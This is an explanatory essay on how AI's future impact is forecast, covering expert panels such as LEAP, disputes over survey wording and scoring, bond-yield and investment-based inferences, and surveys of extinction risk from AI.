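A better test would fix capability for the same years it measures growth. Forecasters could suppose, for example, that from 2040 to 2050 AI can do any job as well as a person at a tenth of the cost, and then forecast growth for 2045–2049. For lower levels of capability, Cunningham suggests using METR's "time horizon", which measures AI by how long its tasks would take a person. Organisers could ask the same people to forecast growth when AI can do tasks that take a day, a month or a year. If sceptical economists and the builders of models like *GATE* gave similar growth rates at every level, Cunningham would be right. If their answers stayed far apart even at full automation, the dispute would be about economics.

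## Asking expert panels how large the impact will be

Karger and colleagues asked about growth, jobs and wealth, but society could change a great deal without much change in any of them. Researchers can also ask experts to judge AI's overall impact directly, a procedure called expert elicitation. The organisers choose a panel, word a question, decide how they will later determine the right answer, collect probabilities and combine them. Each of these steps can change the published percentage.

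The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. It surveys the same people about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years, so it can track how individuals change their minds. Most earlier surveys of AI experts were one-time and included only authors from computer science conferences.

### Who answers

LEAP's organisers wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they drew up lists of highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy organisations. At least one of the first three surveys was completed by 339 experts: 119 from policy, 76 from computer science, 76 from industry and 68 from economics. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies.

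The organisers' lists held 4,013 names, and Murphy and colleagues count 280 of those people, or 7%, as participants. The participation rate was 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for people in industry. The other 59 experts probably joined by another route, such as a recommendation from someone already invited.

A low response rate biases a survey's average only if the people who answer hold different views from those who don't. Suppose half the people invited to a survey think there is a 60% chance that AI will have an enormous impact and the other half think there is a 20% chance, so the true average is 40%. If 10% of the first group answer but only 5% of the second, the survey's average will be about 47%.

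Murphy and colleagues looked for such differences between respondents and invitees. The two groups had similar amounts of experience, and their most cited computer scientists were about equally prominent. But 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees. Effective altruism is a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible, and the organisers applied the label generously, including anyone who worked on AI safety. People from the top AI companies made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents.

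To correct for this, the organisers give some answers more weight than others. Halving the weight of each person with ties to effective altruism, and raising everyone else's by about a fifth, would bring that group's share of the total weight from 28% back to 14%. If its members gave an average probability of 50% and everyone else 30%, this would lower the overall average from 36% to 33%. In LEAP's real data, reweighting did not change the typical forecast, and the largest change in any expert forecast was about 0.4 standard deviations.

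As in the survey by Karger and colleagues, weighting can't correct for beliefs that make some people more willing to take part. Experts also dropped out, and the number who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and the second, but by only 4% after that.

### How LEAP rewards accuracy

Each survey has five or six forecasting questions, and the organisers supply background data and detailed rules for settling each answer. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median superforecaster 90 minutes. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, superforecasters $1,000 and members of the public $8 per survey. Participants can also win prizes for accurate forecasts and for the best written explanations.

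An accuracy prize encourages honesty only under a suitable scoring rule. One such rule for a yes-or-no question is:

penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% to sound confident raises it to 0.30, and reporting 50% to be cautious raises it to 0.25.

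The organisers can't score panellists, though, until they know what happened. Published data can settle questions about investment in AI or its use of electricity. No official statistic measures whether AI progress was "rapid", so for questions of this kind LEAP uses the later verdict of its own panel. Prizes are also a weak incentive for accuracy on questions about 2040, because panellists would have to wait until then for the result.

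### The dispute over the scenario question

LEAP's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, similar to those in the survey by Karger and colleagues. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer without human help. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP's panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The experts' average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

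Murphy and colleagues first reported this as "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. The press also reported it as a probability, and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the figure as the odds experts give to the technology leaders' timeline.

A predicted share of votes differs from a probability. In this invented example, all three experts expect 23% of the panel to vote for "rapid".

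| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Votes for "rapid" if it happens | Votes for "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 80% | 20% | 4 + 19 = 23% |
| B | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23 + 0 = 23% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 5% | 20 + 3 = 23% |

Expert A thinks rapid progress is very unlikely but expects a fifth of the panel to say it has happened even if it hasn't. Expert C thinks it is quite likely but expects the panel to be slow to recognise it. Only Expert B, who trusts the panel to be unanimous and correct, gives an answer equal to their own probability of rapid progress.

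In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, compares the survey's question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Bouchard points out that the sensible answers are close to 0% and 100%, and neither is the chance of an eruption.

The blogger titotal took up the argument in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). The best answer depends on the scoring rule. If the organisers penalise the square of the error, as titotal reports they do, respondents should give the expected share, which is 23% for all three experts in the table. If they penalised the absolute error, the best answers would be 20%, 0% and 5%. The scenario descriptions run to more than three pages, and titotal doubts that many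 people worked this out after reading them.

Some respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, as one superforecaster on the panel has said he did. If everyone had misread the question this way, the first version of the report would have been right by accident, but nobody can now tell how many did. Members of the public gave rapid progress 26%, more than the experts did, even though they expected less progress than the experts in 71% of LEAP's comparisons. Perhaps people who found the question confusing split their votes fairly evenly among the three options, which would pull every answer towards a third.

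Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, told titotal that the institute asked about the panel so that it could reward accuracy and separate one person's stubborn opinion from the judgement of their peers. Even if Bob would call progress rapid whatever happens, his forecast of what the others will say is still useful. Karger also said that the question has little effect on the report's five main findings, because each rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts that but still considers the question one of the few about AI progress as a whole, and the one most likely to be quoted.

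By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The new wording describes the question accurately, but readers still can't tell from it what respondents had in mind. titotal suggests asking people for their own probability first, then for the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and then for the share of the panel that would agree with them if they turned out to be right. Most readers want the first answer, and the other two can be scored.

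### The anchoring objection

Bouchard's original objection was to the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can resolve most customer complaints, plan and book a week's family holiday as well as a good travel agent, and make songs that listeners rate as highly as a major record label's. Bouchard thinks the chance of all this by 2030 is well below one in a thousand. Respondents have no option for little or no progress, so they may treat the abilities labelled "slow" as the least that could happen and raise all their estimates, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

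Wording can matter this much. Bouchard cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the median date for AI matching people differed by 69 years depending on whether the question was about "tasks" or "occupations". The Forecasting Research Institute's own earlier survey on human extinction produced an even larger gap between two ways of asking.

One of the report's authors replied in the comments on Bouchard's post that respondents had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covers a future with no progress at all. The author believes the panel understood this, and added that some people had complained that the slow scenario had already come true. The author agreed that the report should have mentioned the "best match" condition, and said that LEAP would include experiments on framing.

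Newer evidence makes the slow scenario look less extreme than Bouchard thought, at least for software. In that scenario, AI completes about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person about three hours. The scenario could still have anchored the panellists' answers, because even a realistic scenario can influence them. To measure the effect, the organisers would have to show randomly chosen panellists a version with an option for stagnation and compare their answers with those of the other panellists.

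### AI's level on the Richter scale in 2040

LEAP has another question about overall impact that avoids some of these problems. Respondents divided 100% probability among levels 5 to 10 of Silver's Technological Richter Scale for AI's net impact on society by the end of 2040. The levels include both a disappointing technology and a new epoch, so respondents don't have to assume a minimum amount of progress. LEAP first asked the question in the summer of 2025 and repeated it in April and May 2026. The table shows the average probabilities.

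| Level | Experts, 2025 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 | Public, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | 37% | 30% | 34.5% | 57% |
| 8, such as electricity | 31% | 35% | 34% | 21% |
| 9 or 10 | 32% | 35% | 31.5% | 22% |

In 2026 the experts gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, a total of 35% for the top two levels. The superforecasters gave 23% and 8.5%. The public's estimates remained well below those of both groups.

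Some of the change between the experts' columns could be due to different people answering. To rule this out, the institute also compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. Among them, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The average for members of the public who answered twice rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25. The experts' rise of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level.

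About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by that much, so the experts' small average rise is the net result of larger changes that mostly cancel out. Some of these people may have just answered a hard question differently on another day. The level each person thought most likely shifted more clearly. The share of experts who chose level 8 rose from 38% in 2025 to 53% in 2026, and the superforecasters' most common choice rose from level 7 to level 8.

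The gap between the two groups' averages halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. Both groups may have responded to the same progress in AI, but LEAP also publishes its results, so panellists can see what the others think. Their closer agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they could not see each other's forecasts.

In their written explanations, experts with high forecasts argue that AI could replace human labour in most fields, that it will help improve itself, and that 2040 is a long way off for a technology moving this fast. Those with low forecasts expect growth to level off, as bacterial growth does. They also doubt that AI can supply much of what people want, such as cheaper and better healthcare.

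Profession explains little of the disagreement among experts. Murphy and colleagues compared the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers on 14 questions. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance. Most of the groups had fewer than 80 people, so the study could have missed moderate differences, but it is still evidence against the common belief that economists as a group are more sceptical than the other groups.

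A 35% chance of level 9 or above seems hard to reconcile with economists' forecasts of 2.5% growth. Part of the explanation is that Silver puts the printing press at level 9, and world growth hardly changed for centuries after its invention. An expert could expect AI to change politics, learning and daily life as much as printing did and still forecast ordinary growth. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has predicted a much larger change, ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times as fast. That would probably be level 10 on Silver's scale, which the experts give an 11% chance.

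None of these figures is an estimate for the century. In the same 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. This means AI that does better than nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as they do. If it comes, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of such AI by 2039. So the experts' forecasts for 2040 mostly describe a world without it, and their forecasts for 2100 could be much higher. The institute's next survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was about catastrophes.

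### Averages, medians and tails

The 11% for level 10 is an average, and very different sets of answers could produce it. Every expert might have answered 11%, or a panel of five might have answered 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 45%. In the second case the median is 2%, because a median doesn't depend on how far the highest answer is from the rest.

Murphy and colleagues use averages for the Richter-scale and scenario questions because average probabilities always add up to 100%, while medians may not. Suppose one expert gives levels 8, 9 and 10 probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, a second gives them 10%, 80% and 10%, and a third gives them 20%, 10% and 70%. The medians are 20%, 15% and 10%, which add up to only 45%. For most other questions, such as how many work hours AI will assist, the institute reports the median expert's answer.

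The choice between the average and the median matters most for extreme outcomes. If each level of Silver's scale were ten times as powerful as the one below, level 10 would account for about 80% of the expected impact in the experts' 2026 forecast, despite having a probability of only 11%. Replacing the 11% with 2% would cut the expected impact by almost two-thirds. The average is better for estimating the expected impact because it preserves the views of a minority who may be right, but it also preserves mistakes. If 5 out of 250 experts carelessly gave level 10 a probability of 100% instead of 0%, the average would rise by two percentage points and the median would barely move.

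LEAP's organisers also pool forecasts, as Karger and colleagues did for growth. The median expert in 2025 expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, and gave a 50% chance that the figure would fall between about 9% and 28%. The middle half of the pooled distribution was wider, from 7% to 35%, because it includes disagreement between experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty. Across all LEAP questions that allow the comparison, the two contribute about equally to the spread.

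However, a pooled range can be too wide. If two forecasters have different evidence, someone with all the evidence could usually make a narrower forecast than either of them, but pooling their distributions never produces such a forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite a proof that pooling well-calibrated forecasts gives a badly calibrated result, so a pooled range is better as a summary of what experts believe than as a forecast.

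### The economists' statement of 2026

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers published a joint statement on AI. The signatories included 16 Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement. Within days the number of signatories was approaching 2,000, as Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported.

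They wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". They added that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. It could bring risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as higher living standards. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to steer AI so that it complements people.

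The words "may" and "could" make the statement almost useless as a forecast, because an economist who sees a 2% chance of such a transformation and one who sees a 60% chance can both sign it. Daron Acemoglu signed, although his best-known estimate is a productivity gain of 0.66% in ten years. His signature is consistent with that estimate, because he signed mainly because he wants to redirect AI away from replacing workers. Cunningham signed because of uncertainty, and compared the situation to driving in fog. Axios attributes the broad support to wording that was "tight and vague".

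Signing the statement also meant endorsing both a forecast and a policy, so a refusal to sign is hard to interpret. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, publicly attacked the statement but agreed that AI might have big effects. He objected to policymakers steering a technology they don't yet understand. In a survey, he could have given a high probability of transformation and opposed regulation in a separate answer.

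We also know how many people were invited to take a survey, whereas nobody knows how many economists saw the statement and declined to sign it, or how many signed because colleagues had. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists about AI's effect on jobs, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three gains. Sixteen people are too few to represent the profession, but their answers show disagreement, which a list of signatures can't.

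LEAP and similar surveys usually report anonymous totals, but the statement names its signatories, so anyone can look up their interests. Korinek is on leave at Anthropic, for example, and PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders and Economists Call for AI Guardrails to Protect Workers* counts ten signatories affiliated with that company and six with OpenAI. Signing also takes only a minute, so the statement attracts people who would never spend hours on a questionnaire. It is therefore good evidence that many leading economists now take seriously the possibility of an AI transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. To find out how likely they think it is, someone would have to ask each of them for a probability and a date.

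## Reading expectations from interest rates and share prices

An investor who misjudges AI can lose a lot of money, whereas an economist who signs a statement about it risks almost nothing. Market prices combine the bets of many such investors, so they may contain a forecast that doesn't depend on a survey. Most researchers who look for this forecast start with government bonds, because very fast growth should affect interest rates across the whole economy, whichever companies profit.

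### Growth, extinction and the interest rate

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save for that time, and would rather borrow and spend some of their future income now. If most people try to do this, there are too many borrowers and too few lenders, so the real rate rises until the two balance. Economists write the relation as:

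r = ρ + γg

In the equation r = ρ + γg, r is the real interest rate and g is the growth of consumption per person. Impatience, ρ, is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it comes later, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. Economists usually put γ between 0.5 and 5, so with ρ still at 1%, growth of 30% could imply a rate anywhere from 16% to 151%.

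People who may not be alive in twenty years also have less reason to save. A yearly risk of extinction, δ, therefore adds directly to the rate:

r = ρ + δ + γg

If growth is 2%, an extinction risk of 1% a year raises the interest rate from 3% to 4%. Hopes of enormous wealth also raise the rate, so we could not tell from a high rate whether investors expected wealth or extinction.

Uncertainty about growth lowers the interest rate, because people save more when they might end up poor. In the standard case, the reduction is half of γ² times the variance of growth. If growth has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the rate falls by 0.5 points when γ is 1 and by 2 points when γ is 2.

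### The argument from low rates

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this relation in *AGI and the EMH* to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and Chow and colleagues note that a 50-year British bond had yielded −2.4% in 2021. Anyone who bought it then and held it to the end would get back about 30% of their purchasing power. Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is probably decades away or markets are badly wrong.

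The argument works only if growth affects interest rates in practice as well as in theory. Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relation, partly because they used short-term rates, which central banks raise and lower to steer the economy. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of the argument, instead uses long-term bonds that compensate lenders for inflation. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The paper also uses professional forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries, and finds higher real rates where forecasters expected faster growth.

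This is reasonable evidence about ordinary changes in growth. But the British data begin in 1985, so they cover fewer than two separate 20-year periods. In the survey data, Chow and colleagues drop cases where expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, to limit the influence of outliers. Applying the result to growth of 30% therefore goes far beyond the sample. The simple formula is also wrong about the level of rates in normal times. With growth of 2%, it predicts a rate of 3% for 2022, but the actual rate was 1.6%.

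Chow and colleagues list cases in which fast growth would leave interest rates unchanged. If AI keeps supplying new goods that people badly want, extra money stays valuable however rich they get. The same is true if people care only about how much they have compared with others. A June 2026 revision keeps the main argument and covers these exceptions in its appendix.

### What a low rate rules out

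Interest rates would hardly change if investors gave transformative AI a modest probability. Suppose growth will be 2% for 20 years, with some chance that it then jumps to 30% for the next ten. The table applies the same theory, with ρ at 1% and γ at 1, to a bond that pays once, after 30 years. The last column replaces the jump in growth with an equal chance of extinction before the bond matures.

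| Probability investors give the event | Real yield, explosive growth | Real yield, extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 11.2% |

If people were certain of explosive growth, the yield would rise to almost 12%, but a 10% chance of it adds only a third of a percentage point. People save mainly for the futures in which they will need the money, and with a 90% chance of ordinary growth, they still need nearly all of their savings. A larger boom would add little more to the yield, since even a 10% chance of infinite wealth would raise it no more than a 10% chance of extinction does.

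Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors were not close to certain of explosive growth within 20 years. They are very weak evidence against investors having given it a 10 or 20% chance, which many of the experts surveyed would consider high. LEAP's experts gave an 11% chance that AI would bring a new epoch by 2040. If every investor shared that view, the 30-year yield would be at most about 0.4 percentage points higher.

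### Bond yields around model releases

One can also look at how interest rates change when news about AI arrives, instead of judging their level. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bonds around the release of major models. The first version covered releases in 2023 and 2024, and the July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

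The researchers add up the daily changes in yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after it. To see whether chance could explain the result, they repeat the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates per year as there were releases. They also divide the releases into good and bad news about the speed of AI progress. A release counts as good news if the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around that time, as it did for 17 of the 30 releases.

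Yields fell around model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The drop began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models, and lasted for about six weeks after it. Yields fell mainly around good news and did not rise around bad news.

The result is unlikely to be due to chance over the shorter window, 15 days either side of a release, because it remains statistically significant after a correction for testing many bonds at once. Over the longer window, the result for all releases together does not remain significant after this correction, but the result for good news alone does. The result also holds when Andrews and Farboodi leave out any single release, but leaving out certain sets of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

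The 30 releases provide fewer than 30 independent observations. Thirty windows of 61 trading days come to 1,830 days, but the whole period has only about 800, so the windows overlap heavily. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but this works fully only if yields respond to every release in the same way.

### Why good news might lower yields

In the simple theory, yields fall if people expect slower growth, less risk of extinction or more uncertainty. Andrews and Farboodi find that uncertainty explains little. With γ at 2, the average release would have lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points.

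The first figure adds up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points over 30 releases. Investors who initially expected 2% growth would now expect about 0.5%, which is hard to believe after three years of rapid progress in AI. Andrews and Farboodi call the sizes surprising and some of the model's assumptions implausible, so they consider other explanations.

Inequality could keep interest rates low even if AI speeds up growth. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objected to Chow and colleagues that "economic growth" is not one thing. If AI makes shareholders rich but threatens wages, workers may save more even while the economy grows faster. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes results from a model of such an economy by Caleb Maresca of New York University. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate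 on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. The fall in wages in Korinek and Suh's scenario would give workers a similar reason to save.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall around the release of closed models but rise around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This would fit the inequality explanation if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but other differences between the companies that release each type could also explain it.

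Another possibility is that government debt becomes safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would make it easier for the United States to repay its debt, so lenders would accept a lower rate. If so, the price of insurance against an American default should also fall when a good model comes out, but Andrews and Farboodi find no clear change in it.

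These explanations differ on whether investors expect faster or slower growth. The study is therefore good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it can't provide a growth forecast.

### Rising rates since 2020

Real rates have risen in recent years, as Chow and colleagues would expect if more investors had come to believe in transformative AI. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) look for the cause. They study the natural rate, which is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. They use bond prices to estimate it as the average short-term real rate investors expect five to ten years ahead. By 2025, their estimate was about one percentage point above its low of 2020 or 2021.

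Over the three days around each of 26 release dates, the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, depending on the estimate. News about government budgets explains about a fifth of the rate's overall rise, and meetings of the US central bank explain none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

Investors also learn about AI from leaks, research papers and company accounts, so three-day windows could miss much of its effect. But most of the rise came between 2021 and 2023, partly before ChatGPT's release, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to AI.

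### Share prices and AI investment

Faster growth affects share prices in two opposite ways. It increases companies' profits, but it also raises interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. If we ignore risk and assume that a company's dividends grow with the economy forever, its shares are worth next year's dividend divided by r − g. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, r − g is always 1%, so the shares cost 100 times the dividend whether growth is 2% or 30%. With γ at 2, a rise in growth from 2% to 3% lowers the price from 33 to 25 times the dividend.

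Extinction risk would lower share prices further. Chow and colleagues add that a share index would miss the gains of a privately held AI company, as OpenAI was when they wrote. In Andrews and Farboodi's study, neither the S&P 500 index of large American companies nor the chipmaker Nvidia's share price moved much differently around AI model releases than around random dates.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) infers companies' expectations from their spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, with about $755 billion forecast for 2026. In the Wachters' model, a company adds equipment until the last dollar spent just pays for itself, and the best amount of equipment rises in proportion to productivity. Under this model, the surge in spending up to 2027 makes sense only if AI companies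 expect to become about 2.7 times as productive.

That one jump would add about five percentage points to US GDP by 2030, several times Acemoglu's ten-year figure. The Wachters then suppose a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. In the most extreme case, GDP is 58 points higher by 2030 according to their abstract, or about 40 according to their introduction. They use share prices to estimate a 4% yearly chance of further jumps after that, and expect long-run growth of about 7% a year.

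Even so, the safe interest rate in their model rises by only about half a percentage point, because growth is so uncertain that people still want safe savings. The simple formula with γ at 1 would put the rate at 8%. Anyone who accepts their model can't infer slow growth from low interest rates.

The 2.7 comes from investment data, but the 50% chances are an assumption, and they produce most of the range. Company executives can also be wrong. Each company may invest because falling behind a rival would be worse, even if the industry as a whole loses money. The companies might also earn their money back by taking customers from other businesses, which would add much less to GDP. In 2025 the five companies spent less than 2% of what the planner in GATE's default run invests that year.

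### Whether investors can act on their beliefs

Prices reflect the views of people with money to invest, and perhaps few of them have thought seriously about explosive growth. Chow and colleagues reply that prices can still reflect the prospect of such growth when ordinary savers ignore it, as long as professional investors foresee it and trade on it. A professional who expected rates to rise could sell long-term bonds short, which means borrowing and selling them now to buy back later at a lower price. If the real yield on a single-payment 30-year bond rose from 1.6% to 4.6%, its price would fall by 58%. The investor could profit once other investors started to expect transformative AI, even if it had not yet arrived.

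That could still take longer than the investor can afford. If the yield first fell by one percentage point, the bond would become 35% more expensive, and lenders might demand cash that the investor did not have. Large funds could survive this more easily, but their managers may lose clients after a few bad years. A correct forecast of extinction is even harder to profit from, because the investor has to collect and spend the money beforehand. Market prices could therefore stay wrong about AI for years, although the chance to profit makes them more likely to reflect what most professionals believe.

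Other influences on interest rates are also large compared with the effect of a modest probability of transformative AI. Christensen and Rudebusch cite an older estimate that long-term real rates rise by about 0.25 percentage points when the expected government deficit grows by 1% of GDP. On that estimate, a deficit increase of less than 1.5% of GDP would raise the yield as much as a 10% chance of explosive growth does in the table. Ageing populations and pension funds' demand for long bonds also affect rates. Researchers can allow for these influences by studying changes in the days or weeks around AI news, as Andrews and Farboodi do, but they then learn how investors revised their expectations, not what those expectations were.

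Bond yields can't be used to infer what investors expect for the whole century, because bonds mature too soon. A 30-year bond bought in 2026 matures in 2056, so its yield would not reflect explosive growth beginning in 2060, even if every investor were certain of it. A 50-year bond would still mature in 2076. LEAP's median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050 if it comes this century, which leaves six years for it to affect growth before today's 30-year bonds mature.

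## Putting catastrophe and non-monetary benefits into the estimate

A median growth forecast can fail to reflect a small chance of human extinction or of explosive growth. An average includes the risk of extinction but gives it little weight. A 5% chance of extinction by 2100 lowers expected output in that year by 5%, about as much as a two-year delay in growth at 2.5% a year. GDP also leaves out most of the value of curing a disease or living a decade longer. Forecasters who care most about such outcomes have to estimate them separately and then find a way to weigh them against money.

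### Superforecasters and experts on extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and read another team's arguments before giving their final forecasts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

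The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median expert gave 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists. Individual answers varied far more than these medians. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the lowest twentieth of answers on AI were below one in a million and the highest twentieth were above 37%.

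The organisers had hoped that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would combine into one good estimate, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the two groups did not converge. Each had a reason to distrust the other, because people who fear AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two.

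In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. After weeks of discussion, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%. Their estimates of the chance that AI would do humanity very serious harm within the next thousand years were much closer, at about 30% and 40%. So much of their disagreement was about when serious harm would come, which matters a great deal for an estimate that ends in 2100.

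### How wording moves the answer

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about the long run in four surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In one question, respondents divide 100% among five outcomes of very advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the 2023 survey, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which a simple good-or-bad question would not have shown.

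Respondents also estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Other respondents estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome, and their median was 10%, with a mean of 19.4%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so it can't be more likely than AI causing the outcome in any way. The more specific wording probably made the danger easier to picture.

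In September 2026, AI Impacts published the results of its latest survey, which researchers had answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that for the general question, the mean had risen to 18.3% and the median had doubled to 10%. The small rise in the mean is a better guide to how much opinion changed, because people tend to answer in round numbers, which can make the median jump. When AI Impacts pooled all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If just two in a hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have dropped below 10%.

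About 10% of those invited to the latest survey replied, and AI Impacts thinks the sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at academic conferences. Who responds can greatly affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at an event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before anyone had spoken.

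Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking researchers about extinction promotes the idea that AI might cause it. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that their methods are more robust than people think. A study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, cited by Portfolio, gives the objection some support, since only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended answer. But this is compatible with the surveys' extinction estimates, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fake videos, which are certain.

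The format of the answer can matter even more than the wording. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million when they were given examples of rare events and answered with odds. Few people have a feel for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, and on a percentage scale both look like zero. A respondent who wants to say "unlikely, but possible" may pick 1% or 5% without meaning either number. XPT participants had months to think and practice with probabilities, so they should be less prone to this, though nobody has shown that the format doesn't affect them.

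The size of the event a forecast covers needs as much care as the wording of the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single very bad computer failure could cause losses that large, whereas extinction in the XPT meant the death of nearly everyone.

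### Risks and benefits in the same survey

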